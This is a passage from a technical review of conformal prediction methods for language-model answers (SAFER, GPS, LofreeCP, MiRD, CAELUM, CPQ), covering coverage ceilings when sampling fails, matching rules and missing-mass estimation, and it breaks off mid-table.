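Raising the cap on draws may not help much. On CoQA, the failure rate of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 37.2% with one draw to about 22.3% with 19, where it had nearly levelled off. The matching rule can make a larger difference. Hu and colleagues found that lowering the similarity threshold from 0.7 to SAFER's default of 0.6 cut the failure rate at ten draws from 10.1% to 3.4%. The lower threshold makes strict targets achievable partly by accepting looser matches as correct.

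### Filtering what was sampled

SAFER's second stage filters the samples at a separate error rate β. It calibrates the filter only on questions whose samples include an admissible answer, so it also drops the questions where sampling failed. This is legitimate here because the first stage has already counted those failures in α, and β applies only to questions where sampling succeeded.

The default filter scores an answer by the negative logarithm of its likelihood, so it needs token probabilities. With α and β both at 0.05, the limit on the overall miss rate is 9.75%, and five open models had miss rates between 7.7% and 8.9% on TriviaQA. With β = 0.1, filtering cut the average number of samples for LLaMA-3.1-8B from 7.9 to 5.5.

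For closed models, Wang and colleagues replace likelihood with 1 minus the frequency. When they tested this version on GPT-4o-mini with CoQA, sampling failed on 22.9% of questions at α = 0.25. For α of 0.45 or more, the rate stayed at 29.6%, which is presumably how often a single draw fails.

The frequency filter worked less smoothly. With α fixed at 0.25, the overall miss rate stayed at 22.9% as β rose from 0.05 to 0.2, so the filter removed no admissible answers even though β permitted some loss. At β = 0.3, the miss rate rose to an average of 39.0%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Ties in frequency would produce this pattern.

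### Confidence in one calibration set

Like any split conformal guarantee, TRON's guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, even once it includes the failed questions. If many users each calibrated on their own 1,000 questions, nearly half of them could have a failure rate above α. SAFER's first stage guarantees that at most one user in 20 would, and *Conformal Language Modeling* gives the same kind of guarantee. A hospital that calibrates once and relies on the result for a year would probably prefer SAFER's guarantee.

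The stronger guarantee requires more calibration data because, even if sampling never fails during calibration, the user needs enough questions to rule out a failure rate above α.

| Allowed failure rate α | Questions needed, average guarantee | Questions needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 299 |

The Clopper–Pearson bound also needs independent questions, not just exchangeable ones.

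A method that guarantees only an average error rate can also provide the stronger guarantee if the user sets a stricter target. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Deep Generative Models via Reduction to Conformal Regression* (Shahrokhi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strict the target must be. To be 95% confident of at most 10% misses, a user would need to target an average error rate of 5.3% with 113 calibration questions, or 9.0% with 4,486.

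Wang and colleagues claim 95% confidence for SAFER as a whole, but their proof doesn't establish it. The second stage uses conformal risk control, a method related to split conformal prediction that bounds the error rate only on average over calibration sets. The probability that a particular calibration set gives a filter with an error rate above β can therefore be much higher than 5%.

The experiments are consistent with this. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.4 on TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B missed on an average of 41.75% of test questions, against a limit of 43%, with a standard deviation of 1.95 points between random splits. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about a quarter of the splits exceeded the limit, although chance variation in the test questions accounts for part of that. A user who needs 95% confidence in the final sets should also apply a confidence bound to the filter.

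### Predicting how many draws a question needs

TRON and SAFER draw the same number of answers for every question, which wastes calls on easy questions and provides too few answers for hard ones. Generative Prediction Sets (GPS), by Shahrokhi and colleagues, predicts how many answers to draw for each question before drawing any. The user can therefore send all the requests at once, whereas CPQ must update its estimate of the missing mass as the samples arrive.

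GPS first trains a predictor on a separate set of questions. It samples each training question repeatedly, estimates the chance that one draw is admissible, and learns to predict this chance, f, from the question alone. Keeping the chance that k independent draws all fail, (1 − f)^k, at or below α requires

k = ⌈ln α / ln(1 − f)⌉

draws. Suppose a strong model answers "Bryn Mawr" 90% of the time. For α = 0.1, one draw is enough. A weaker model that gives this answer only 5% of the time needs 45, since ln 0.1 / ln 0.95 = 44.9.

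The predictor will make mistakes, so GPS adds a conformal correction. On each calibration question, it records how many draws beyond the predicted number the model needed, counting zero if the prediction was sufficient. If none of the M allowed draws succeeds, GPS records the first success as draw M + 1. It then takes the shortfall at the usual conformal rank and adds it to every new prediction. With a correction of 2, the strong model would get three draws and the weak one 47.

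If the total exceeds the cap, GPS abstains on that question only. This is the main practical difference from SAFER, which has to answer all questions or none. If the predictor output the same low number for every question, GPS would reduce to TRON's first stage with the failed questions kept.

### The cost of a rare answer

Suppose a user has 1,000 questions and wants to miss an admissible answer on at most 10% of them. Each draw is admissible with probability 0.9 for 800 of the questions, 0.2 for 150 and 0.05 for the other 50. A fixed budget of five draws per question meets the target, while a budget of four falls just short. The table compares the five-draw budget with GPS, assuming a perfect predictor, no correction and no cap.

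| Questions | Chance per draw | Draws each, GPS | Total draws, GPS | Misses, GPS | Misses, five draws each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.90 | 1 | 800 | 80 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.20 | 11 | 1,650 | 13 | 49 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 45 | 2,250 | 5 | 39 |
| 1,000 | | | 4,700 | 98 | 88 |

GPS uses 4,700 queries and the fixed budget uses 5,000, but they differ mainly in which questions they fail on. The fixed budget fails on 39 of the 50 hardest questions and almost none of the easy ones, whereas GPS fails on about a tenth of each group. To fail on only about a tenth of the hardest questions, a fixed budget would need 45 draws on every question, or 45,000 queries.

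A fixed budget rises sharply once more than a share α of the questions have rare answers. If the hardest group grew from 50 to 150 and the easy group shrank to 700, the fixed budget would rise from 5 draws to 11, or 11,000 queries in total, while GPS would use 9,100.

With a cap of 25 draws, GPS would abstain on the 50 hardest questions in the original example and use only 2,450 queries. But GPS has no filter, so each set contains every distinct answer drawn. For a question that needs 11 draws, the set may be a long list of mostly wrong answers. SAFER's second stage could shorten that list, but it would add a second error rate.

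Training the predictor also takes queries. For MATH, a set of competition problems, Shahrokhi and colleagues used 2,500 questions for training and another 1,250 for calibration. At 25 draws per question, training alone would take 62,500 queries. In the uncapped example, GPS saves 300 queries per 1,000 questions, so it would take about 208,000 questions to save that many. Someone with fewer questions would choose GPS for its fairer distribution of misses or for selective abstention.

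### How well the predictions work

The predictor would ideally use the model's internal values, but these aren't available for a closed model. For GPT-4o-mini, Shahrokhi and colleagues fed each question to Phi-2, a small open model, and trained the predictor on Phi-2's internal values. GPS is therefore not logit-free in the strict sense of using only sampled text, but it doesn't need access to the closed model's internal values. If Phi-2's values poorly predict which questions are hard for GPT-4o-mini, the guarantee still holds, but GPS draws more samples or abstains more often.

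On MATH, GPT-4o-mini produced a correct answer within 25 draws about 85% of the time. Conformal Language Modeling also accepts or refuses whole datasets, so it abstained on every question until the allowed error rate reached 20%. GPS returned some sets at lower allowed error rates by abstaining on the questions it predicted to be hard. It lost this advantage on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, which Shahrokhi and colleagues attribute to the dataset having only 150 training questions.

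Abstentions make the coverage figures look better than they are. GPS treats an abstention as a set of all possible answers, which counts as covered. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, GPS ran with GPT-4o-mini at a setting meant to give 95% confidence of at most 10% misses. Coverage was 96%, but GPS abstained on 84% of the problems, so only about 12% got a finite set with a working program. For the problems it did answer, it drew about 25 programs each, of which about five were distinct. (The paper's table seems to have these last two columns the wrong way round.)

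## The limit on coverage when no sampled answer is correct

SAFER and GPS sometimes abstain because a set of sampled answers can't contain an answer that the model never gave. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* includes an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. When asked which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, the model answered Antwerp in 72% of 50 samples and Madrid in the other 28%. The reference answer is Amsterdam. Changing the threshold or using a better score can't add Amsterdam to a prediction set made from these samples.

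Let f be the sampling-failure rate, the share of questions for which no sampled answer is admissible. A set made only of sampled answers can contain an admissible answer only for the remaining questions, so its coverage is at most 1 − f. This limit holds for any score and calibration method, including methods that score sampled answers by their token probabilities. It does not apply to multiple-choice questions if the user scores every option, including those that were never sampled.

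### What calibration does at the ceiling

Suppose a user wants 90% coverage and has 1,000 calibration questions. For 150 of them, no sampled answer is correct, so LofreeCP's rule gives them infinite scores. The threshold is the 901st smallest score, but only 850 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite and every sampled answer enters the prediction set. Coverage on new questions is about 85%.

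| Error rate α | Rank needed | Threshold | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 951 | infinite | 85% |
| 0.10 | 901 | infinite | 85% |
| 0.15 | 851 | infinite | 85% |
| 0.16 | 841 | finite | 84% |
| 0.20 | 801 | finite | 80% |

The first three error rates give identical sets. Even α = 0.15 is slightly too strict, because its threshold is the 851st score, which is infinite. The smallest error rate with a finite threshold is 151/1001, or about 15.1%, which uses the 850th score. In general, with F failures among n calibration questions, the threshold is finite when α ≥ (F + 1)/(n + 1).

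Su and colleagues state LofreeCP's guarantee for every α between 0 and 1. The guarantee holds over that whole range only if an infinite threshold returns every possible answer, including those the model never gave. LofreeCP builds its sets from the sampled answers, so its coverage can't exceed the share of questions for which at least one sampled answer is correct.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the conformal guarantee to other kinds of error, on the condition that the error of the largest possible set never exceeds α. When the only error is a miss, the largest set must always contain a correct answer, so the condition is violated whenever no sampled answer is correct. If no threshold meets the target, the paper's algorithm falls back on the largest set. An implementation for language models should also tell the user when this happens, since the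 sets themselves may look ordinary.

### Promising only what the samples allow

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, calculate a minimum achievable risk level before they build any sets:

α_min = (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₙ)/(n + 1)

Here lᵢ is 1 if no sampled answer to calibration question i is admissible, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues guarantee coverage of 1 − α only when α is at least α_min. In the example, α_min is 150/1001, or just under 15%.

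Their own threshold rule requires slightly more. It looks for the smallest sets that satisfy

n/(n + 1) × L + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where L is the share of calibration questions that the sets miss. Returning every sample still leaves L at 0.15, so the left side can't fall below 151/1001. At α = 0.15, the target is above α_min, yet no threshold satisfies the rule. The derivation allows for a failure on the new question by adding 1 to the count, but the printed formula for α_min omits it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for misses, this threshold rule is the same as the usual conformal rank rule, which confirms 151/1001 as the correct limit.

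The difference is negligible with 1,000 questions but not with a few dozen. With 19 calibration questions and two failures, the formula gives a minimum of 10%, while the threshold rule requires at least 15%.

Sampling error in the calibration set matters more. If the true failure rate is 15%, the rate among 1,000 calibration questions will typically fall between 14% and 16%, and it will be below the true rate about half the time. A user who sets α at the calculated minimum therefore has little assurance that the model can meet it. The Clopper–Pearson bound that SAFER uses gives more assurance. With 150 failures in 1,000 questions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 17%.

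The minimum depends only on the sampled text and the reference answers, so a user can calculate it for a closed model. However, the score that Li and colleagues use to build the sets has three parts, one of which needs token probabilities. The other two measure an answer's average similarity to the other samples and the size of its semantic cluster. When they varied the parts of the score, coverage stayed about the same but set sizes changed. A version without token probabilities should therefore still meet achievable targets, perhaps with larger sets.

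The experiments covered six datasets and five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 20 samples per question. Coverage met the target or came very close when the allowed error rate was above the minimum, and usually fell short when it was below, as the ceiling implies. The ceiling was generally higher than the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer, especially under strict matching. Even when a model's top choice was wrong, its samples often included a correct answer that a prediction set could recover.

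### Separating sampling failures from filtering failures

Hu and colleagues designed MiRD to keep the failed calibration questions that ConU drops. Like TRON and SAFER, it separates misses caused by sampling from misses caused by filtering. If the filter removes every admissible answer on a share s of the successfully sampled questions, the overall miss rate is

f + s(1 − f)

In MiRD, the error rate α limits only s, so the overall miss rate can be higher than α. Hu and colleagues give two upper bounds on the overall miss rate. Let b be the average of (F + 1)/(n + 1) over calibration sets. The example has one calibration set, which gives an estimate of 151/1001 for b.

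- The simple bound is α + b.
- The tighter bound is α + (1 − α)b.

The tighter bound takes into account that the filter can't lose a correct answer on a question where sampling never found one.

MiRD calibrates the filter by scoring the reference answer for every calibration question as 1 minus the answer's cluster frequency. A reference answer that never appeared in the samples gets the top score of 1. The proof assumes that, when sampling succeeds on a new question, the score of its best admissible answer is exchangeable with all the calibration scores. This is stronger than the usual assumption that the questions are exchangeable. It also can't hold exactly if sampling failed on any calibration question, since a successful question never scores 1.

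The method doesn't need the exchangeability assumption. Hu and colleagues point out that giving failed questions a score of 1, instead of dropping them, can only raise the threshold. A higher threshold admits every answer that a lower one would, so coverage on successfully sampled questions can't fall. This argument is a better justification than the assumption, but it works only because failed questions get the highest possible score.

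It also means that both bounds can be much too pessimistic. Every sampled answer scores below 1, so a score of 1 has the same effect as LofreeCP's infinite score. Apart from ties and sampling error, the overall miss rate will be close to α or f, whichever is larger. For the example with 150 failures in 1,000 questions, this gives:

| MiRD's α | Simple bound on misses | Tighter bound | Approximate miss rate |
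|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20.1% | 19.3% | 15% |
| 0.10 | 25.1% | 23.6% | 15% |
| 0.20 | 35.1% | 32.1% | 20% |

A user who wants an overall miss rate of at most 20% could rely on the tighter bound and set α to about 0.058, but the filter would then remove nothing. Setting α to 0.2 would also keep the miss rate near 20%, with shorter sets.

Hu and colleagues tested the complete method on eight open-weight models with TriviaQA, six with CoQA and two with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The average miss rate stayed below both bounds at every error rate they tried. Since the bounds are loose, this is weak evidence for the assumption behind them. MiRD's miss rates were similar to or lower than ConU's, as expected from its higher threshold. In the example, ConU would miss about 23.5% of questions at α = 0.1, compared with 15% for MiRD.

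MiRD produces larger sets as a result. Hu and colleagues argue that the extra size is useful because much of it goes to hard questions, which they define as those where the model's top answer is wrong. With Vicuna-7B on TriviaQA, set size differed more between hard and easy questions under MiRD than under ConU. On CoQA, ConU often gave hard questions smaller sets than easy ones.

### Coverage with 50 answers per question

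The clearest measurements of the limit on coverage come from CAELUM, a method Ilia Azizi published in November 2026. Azizi calls this limit "matchability", the share of questions whose reference answer matches one of the clusters of sampled answers.

CAELUM prompts the model for five clarifications of the question. For a factual question these are alternative wordings, and for an ambiguous one they are meant to be more specific versions. The model then answers each clarification ten times, and CAELUM groups the 50 answers into semantic clusters. An answer's score is the total frequency of the clusters ranked above its own. In the museum example, Antwerp scores 0 and Madrid scores 0.72. CAELUM then divides the score by a weight that grows with the disagreement among the samples, which is meant to give uncertain questions larger sets.

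Azizi tested three small open-weight models on six datasets, with a coverage target of 90%. This was the coverage on the test questions:

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B | Ministral-3-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 67.8% |
| AmbigQA | 66.7% | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenNQ | 70.0% | 73.3% | 55.6% |
| AmbigInst | 93.5% | 85.9% | 93.5% |
| SimpleQA | 36.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |
| PopQA | 53.3% | 48.7% | 37.3% |

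In 16 of the 18 cases, coverage equaled the ceiling. Both exceptions were on AmbigInst, a set of partly ambiguous instructions, where the ceiling was 100% for Qwen3-8B and 88.0% for Ministral. Only two cases reached the 90% target.

The low coverage would be hard to notice from the sets alone, because a small set can look like a sign of confidence. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, Qwen3-8B's sets held an average of only 1.77 answers. They were small because the model had repeated the same few mistakes, and almost two thirds of them contained no correct answer.

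The ceiling also meant that CAELUM's weighting had little effect, because a better score can't improve coverage or shorten the sets when the threshold admits every sampled cluster. In a larger analysis that added Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the failure rate was above 10% for 25 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. With the simplest version of the weight, 97.7% of the sets contained every sampled cluster. Trying a wide range of other weights changed the set size for only 3.7% of test questions.

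### More samples and larger models

Drawing more samples can raise the ceiling. Azizi compared budgets of 5 and 50 answers per question. For the 26 combinations whose ceiling was below 90% with 5 answers, the larger budget raised it by 3.0 to 13.8 percentage points. Adding one answer per clarification (five per question) raised the ceiling by an average of 2.2 points at the start, but by only 0.3 points near the end. On PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, the highest ceiling with 50 answers was 57.2%.

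Switching to a larger model also helped only modestly overall. With 50 fresh answers to each of 2,104 questions, Qwen3-8B produced at least one matching answer for 61.1% of them and Qwen3-32B for 66.0%. The larger model raised the rate from 64.0% to 77.5% on AmbigQA, but only from 35.0% to 36.6% on SimpleQA.

Azizi also tried using Qwen3-32B as a fallback for questions on which a smaller model seemed likely to fail. On PopQA, the fallback gave a covered answer to at most 1.3% of the questions that would otherwise have led to an abstention. On SimpleQA, the calibration procedure disabled the fallback.

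These models are much weaker than the best closed models of late 2026, which probably have higher coverage limits on the same questions. But Mouzouni's tests of GPT-4.1 showed that larger models can also fail to produce a correct answer in any sample.

### How the matching rule moves the ceiling

Whether sampling fails depends partly on what the user counts as a correct answer. Hu and colleagues measured failure rates on TriviaQA under several matching rules. Most of these rules accept an answer if its similarity to the reference exceeds a cut-off. The remaining rule uses entailment between the answer and the reference, and rejects the answer if either text contradicts the other.

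| Model and matching rule | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, similarity 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, similarity 0.6 | 4.9% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, similarity 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 10.7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B, entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

With five samples, raising the similarity cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the failure rate from 1.1% to 13.5%. Drawing 20 samples at the 0.7 cut-off lowers it only to 7.6%. Loosening the cut-off reduces failures without extra samples, but it doesn't improve the answers.

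An experiment with CAELUM shows that results can be perfect by the usual measures of coverage and set size and still be meaningless. Azizi replaced the encoder, the model that converts texts to vectors, and left the sampled answers and numerical cut-offs unchanged. On PopQA with Qwen3-8B, coverage rose from 53.3% to 100%, and every set shrank to a single answer. This happened because the new encoder had put all the sampled answers to each question in one cluster and matched that cluster to the reference.

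Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite reviewed 4,118 cases that Azizi's matching rule had marked as failures and found a correct answer among the samples in 168 of them. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, confirmed only 73 of those. Neither judge reviewed the cases that the rule had marked as successes. Some of these may be wrong, because the rule is lenient and sometimes accepts a text similarity as low as 0.4, so the true ceilings could be lower than the published ones.

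Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, studied models that turn questions into database queries. Their method sampled 50 queries per question, grouped those that returned the same result, and abstained if the largest group was too small. They calibrated it to give wrong answers to at most 10% of all questions. They also had people check both accepted and rejected answers.

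A common way to judge a query is to run it on the benchmark's database and compare the result with that of a reference query. This test can accept a wrong query that happens to return the right result. A stricter test, which compares results on several databases, gave error rates 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher for the same systems.

Two database experts then judged the answers of two of the models without seeing either test's results. They found error rates of 20.0% and 17.2%, about twice the 10% target. The stricter test's error rate was too low for one model and too high for the other, and the experts judged that most of the answers it rejected were not wrong. A stricter matching rule is therefore not necessarily more accurate, and a user needs some human judgments to interpret the reported coverage.

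### Leaving out questions likely to fail

A user who can't raise the ceiling can still reach a high success rate by answering fewer questions. Liu and colleagues cite a result by Kotte on how many questions this must leave out. If a model's error rate μ is above the acceptable rate α, any method that makes no assumptions about the data must abstain on at least a share

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of questions. For a failure rate of 15% and α = 0.1, this is 5.6%. With 1,000 questions, the user would have to skip 56 and pick only ones where sampling fails, which would leave 94 failures among the other 944. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, the user would have to skip at least 59% of the questions.

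That minimum assumes perfect knowledge of which questions will fail. Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict this before any sampling, which would also save the cost of the samples. Its only input is the question, represented by a text vector and a few surface features, such as its length, its first word and how many numbers it contains. CAELUM then calibrates on and answers only the questions that the classifier predicts will succeed.

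Let ρ be the share of the selected questions for which no sampled answer is correct. Azizi proves that coverage within the selected group lies between 1 − α − ρ and 1 − ρ. Coverage still cannot exceed 1 − ρ, but a good classifier raises this limit by keeping ρ small.

Coverage averaged 74% in the selected group and 65% over all questions, an improvement but still far below the 90% target. The comparison includes only 78 of 120 runs. Azizi left out the others because the classifier did little better than chance on the calibration questions or couldn't be trained. A user could apply the same filter, but the coverage theorem doesn't account for it, since the choice of which runs to keep depends on the calibration data.

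A separate test kept all 120 runs and used AI judges to correct some of the matching errors:

| Minimum predicted chance of success | Questions selected | Selected questions with a correct sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96.6% | 67.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.7 | 19.2% | 83.9% |

At the middle setting, ρ is 26.5%, so the theorem guarantees only 63.5% coverage for a nominal target of 90%. Even at the strictest setting, which rejects four out of five questions, the ceiling on coverage is below 84%. In 16 of the 120 runs, this setting rejected every question.

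Better information about the questions might help. PopQA includes a measure of each subject's popularity. In an exploratory test with a simpler classifier, adding this measure raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.80, but the share of selected questions with a correct sample rose only from 71.0% to 75.7%. Users also seldom have such a measure for their own questions.

The models also tended to fail on the same questions. For any two of the three small models, sampling either succeeded for both or failed for both on about 81% of questions, compared with just over 50% if their failures had been unrelated. A classifier trained on one model's results predicted another's almost as well. A user might therefore be able to train the classifier on samples from a cheap open-weight model and apply it to an expensive closed one. This has not yet been shown, because Azizi trained and tested the transferred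 classifiers on the same questions and included no closed models.

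## CPQ: estimating the probability of answers not yet seen

CAELUM handles the limit on coverage by skipping questions on which sampling will probably fail. CPQ (Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle) returns a prediction set for every question but adds an "everything else" label to some of the sets. A "query oracle" is Noorani and colleagues' term for a model that users can only sample from. The label stands for every answer that sampling didn't produce, so a set that includes it always contains the correct answer. But such a set rules out no answers, so CPQ is useful only if it adds the label rarely and to the right questions. It chooses those questions by estimating the missing mass, the probability that the model's next answer would be new.

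### How the label restores coverage

When sampling misses the correct answer to a calibration question, LofreeCP gives that answer an infinite score. CPQ gives it the same score as the question's "everything else" label, which is between 1 and 2. Sampled answers score between 0 and 1. Because all scores are finite, the threshold is finite whenever there are enough calibration questions for the chosen α, and the usual counting argument applies. If the correct answer to a new question scores at or below the threshold, the set contains that answer or, if sampling missed it, the "everything else" label.

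In the earlier example, 150 of the 1,000 calibration questions have no correct sample. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. The 850 correct answers that appeared rank first, so the threshold is the 51st smallest score among the 150 failures. About a third of new questions on which sampling fails will then get the label, which raises coverage from 85% to 90%.

The size of this drawback depends on how many other questions also get the label. If the score separated failures from successes perfectly, the label would appear in about 5% of all sets. If the score were unrelated to failure, about a third of all sets would need it.

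Any fixed rule for scoring the label would give the coverage guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the missing mass. Mouzouni, for example, ranks the label one place after the last sampled answer, which can add it to the prediction set even when all the samples agree. CPQ gives the label a better score when the missing mass is high, so the label tends to appear when the samples disagree.

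Noorani and colleagues derive their scores from the problem of constructing sets that reach the target coverage with the lowest average penalty. Each named answer adds 1 to the penalty, and the label adds much more. The best strategy adds whatever gives the most probability per unit of penalty, so it adds all the sampled answers before any labels.

As a result, a single threshold determines how CPQ treats all questions. If it is below 1, no set has the label, and CPQ works much like an ordinary frequency method. If it is above 1, every set contains all the sampled answers, and the threshold only determines which sets also get the label.

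### What missing mass measures

Let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y to a question. If the draws are independent, t of them all miss y with probability (1 − p(y))^t. Suppose the correct answer, Y, is itself a random draw from the same probabilities. Averaging over Y gives the missing mass after t draws:

θ(t) = E[(1 − p(Y))^t] = Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))^t

For example, suppose a model answers "Bryn Mawr" with probability 0.7, "Princeton" with 0.2 and "Göttingen" with 0.1. After one draw, the missing mass averages 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.46. The average falls to 0.056 after ten draws and 0.004 after 30.

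Noorani and colleagues derive the best scores and the best way to divide up the samples by assuming that the model is right exactly as often as its answer probabilities imply. An answer it gives 20% of the time, for example, would have to be correct 20% of the time. The coverage proof doesn't need this assumption. The sampled text shows only what the model tends to answer, not how often it is right.

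### Counting the answers seen once

The user doesn't know p(y), but can estimate the missing mass from the number of answers that appeared exactly once, called singletons. The Good–Turing estimate is

singletons / t

I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts.

An answer with probability p appears exactly once in t draws with probability t × p(1 − p)^(t − 1). Summing this over all answers gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by t gives Σ p(1 − p)^(t − 1), which is θ(t − 1). The estimate therefore equals, on average, the missing mass one draw earlier. *Forking* (2026) uses the same identity to estimate how often familiar text continues in an unfamiliar way.

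Since missing mass falls with each draw, the estimate is slightly too high on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a result that bounds this bias at 1/t, or ten percentage points with ten samples. After a single draw, the estimate is 1 whatever the model answered.

### Deciding when to stop sampling

Further samples are worth paying for only if they are likely to reduce the missing mass. The expected reduction from the next draw, or gain, is

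θ(t) − θ(t + 1) = Σ p(y)²(1 − p(y))^t

Answers that appeared exactly twice, called doubletons, give an estimate of this. An answer appears exactly twice in t + 2 draws with probability ½(t + 2)(t + 1) × p²(1 − p)^t. The gain is therefore the expected number of doubletons after t + 2 draws, multiplied by 2/((t + 2)(t + 1)). Noorani and colleagues simplify this to

gain ≈ 2 × doubletons / t²

The obvious alternative to the doubleton estimate is to subtract successive Good–Turing estimates. In simulations with two artificial distributions over 100 answers, the doubleton estimate followed the true gain with much less random variation than this difference did.

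The gain matters because the user has a fixed number of queries to spread over many questions. Suppose the model gives one answer to an easy question 95% of the time and another 5% of the time, while a hard question has 20 equally likely answers. After five draws on each, a sixth draw reduces the missing mass by 0.2 percentage points on the easy question and by 3.9 points on the hard one. Moving a draw from the easy question to the hard one therefore lowers the average missing mass without using more queries. The allocation is best when no such move helps, that is, when the gain from another draw is about the same for every question.

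CPQ therefore keeps sampling answers to a question while its estimated gain is above a fixed cut-off. The user chooses the cut-off on one part of the calibration data, so that the average number of draws fits the budget, and uses the other part to set the conformal threshold. The guarantee holds because calibration and test questions follow the same stopping rule, even though some get more draws than others.

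An implementer has to be careful with the signs. The CPQ paper defines the change in missing mass as a negative number, and its pseudocode samples until that number is at or below the cut-off. Taken literally, the pseudocode stops sampling when the gain is large, which is the opposite of the rule in the paper's theorem.

A bigger problem is that the rule would stop every question after one draw, because there can't be any doubletons yet and the estimated gain is therefore zero. The paper doesn't specify an exception, although it acknowledges that estimation can be difficult with very few queries.

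The simplest fix is to require a minimum number of draws, but a small minimum isn't enough. Five draws on the question with 20 equally likely answers are all different 58% of the time. There are then no doubletons, and sampling stops on the question where more draws would help most. Ten draws are all different only about 7% of the time, but a minimum of ten is impossible with the budget of seven draws per question that Noorani and colleagues used in one experiment.

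The estimate can also jump up or down from one draw to the next, while the true gain falls steadily with every draw. Suppose ten samples fall into clusters of 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the estimated gain is 2 × 1/100 = 0.02. If the next draw repeats the answer seen twice, no doubletons remain and the estimate drops to zero. If it repeats one of the singletons, there are two doubletons and the estimate rises to 0.033.

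### From ten samples to a prediction set

Suppose those ten samples are a weak model's answers about where Emmy Noether died. Three answers appear only once, so the estimated missing mass is 3/10 = 0.3. The sampled answers share the remaining 0.7 in proportion to their frequencies. "Princeton", with half the samples, gets 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

| Answer | Samples | Estimated probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
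| Princeton | 5 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Philadelphia | 2 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Bryn Mawr | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Göttingen | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| New York | 1 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| "Everything else" | 0 | 0.30 | 1.70 |

A sampled answer's score is 1 minus its estimated probability, and the label's score is 2 minus the missing mass. With a threshold of 0.9, the set contains Princeton and Philadelphia but not the correct answer. With a threshold of 1.75, the set contains all five towns and the label. The five towns then add no information about which answers are possible, although the user can still see the model's answers and how often each was sampled.

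These scores follow the scaling that Noorani and colleagues describe for their experiments. Their main text gives a different formula for a sampled answer that appeared r times, the Good–Turing formula for individual answers:

(r + 1)/t × (number of answers seen r + 1 times)/(number seen r times)

This formula fails on small samples. No town appeared six times, so "Princeton" would get an estimated probability of zero and a score of 1, worse than the 0.93 for a town that appeared once. *Besting Good–Turing* notes that people usually apply the formula only to rare items and use plain frequencies for common ones. Coverage would still hold without this fix, but the sets would drop the most frequent answers first.

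### Tests on three tasks

Noorani and colleagues tested CPQ on 250 questions about identifying geometric shapes from drawing commands, 250 about working out dates, and 300 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Llama-3 8B answered the first two sets and Mixtral-8x7B answered the third. Both models have open weights and are now old. Llama-3 8B also grouped the answers by meaning. The results are averages over 50 random splits into calibration and test questions.

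The CPQ paper compares CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and with SCOPE-Gen, a related method from *Conformal Generative Modeling with Improved Sample Efficiency through Sequential Greedy Filtering* (2024). SCOPE-Gen starts with a set of sampled answers and prunes it with a sequence of filters. It calibrates each filter separately, so fewer answers have to be checked for correctness, which matters when the checker is a doctor or another expert.

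Neither competitor has an "everything else" label, so Noorani and colleagues added one to both. They also matched CPQ's average number of queries to that of the competitors. When they extended the comparison to more coverage targets, they gave CPQ the smaller of the two competitors' query budgets.

| Task | Target coverage | Label use, Conformal Language Modeling | Label use, SCOPE-Gen | Label use, CPQ |
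|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Shapes | 90% | 77% | 93% | 76% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |
| Dates | 90% | 63% | 92% | 72% |
| GSM8K | 90% | 54% | 10% | 0% |
| GSM8K | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| GSM8K | 97% | 74% | 56% | 48% |

CPQ used the label least in every row except dates at 90%, where Conformal Language Modeling used it less but reached only 84% coverage. CPQ's coverage stayed within about one percentage point of its target throughout.

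On shapes and dates, CPQ has little or no advantage over Conformal Language Modeling at 90% coverage. About three quarters of CPQ's sets there include the label, so they exclude no answers. On GSM8K, raising the target from 95% to 97% tripled the share of sets with the label, although the query budgets may also have differed. The 16% figure had a standard deviation of 14 percentage points across random splits.

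A further test compared full CPQ with two simpler versions on SimpleQA, using GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. The first version draws the same number of answers for every question and builds its sets with a simpler rule. The second adds adaptive sampling but keeps the simpler rule.

| Target coverage | Label use, fixed sampling | Label use, adaptive sampling | Label use, full CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|
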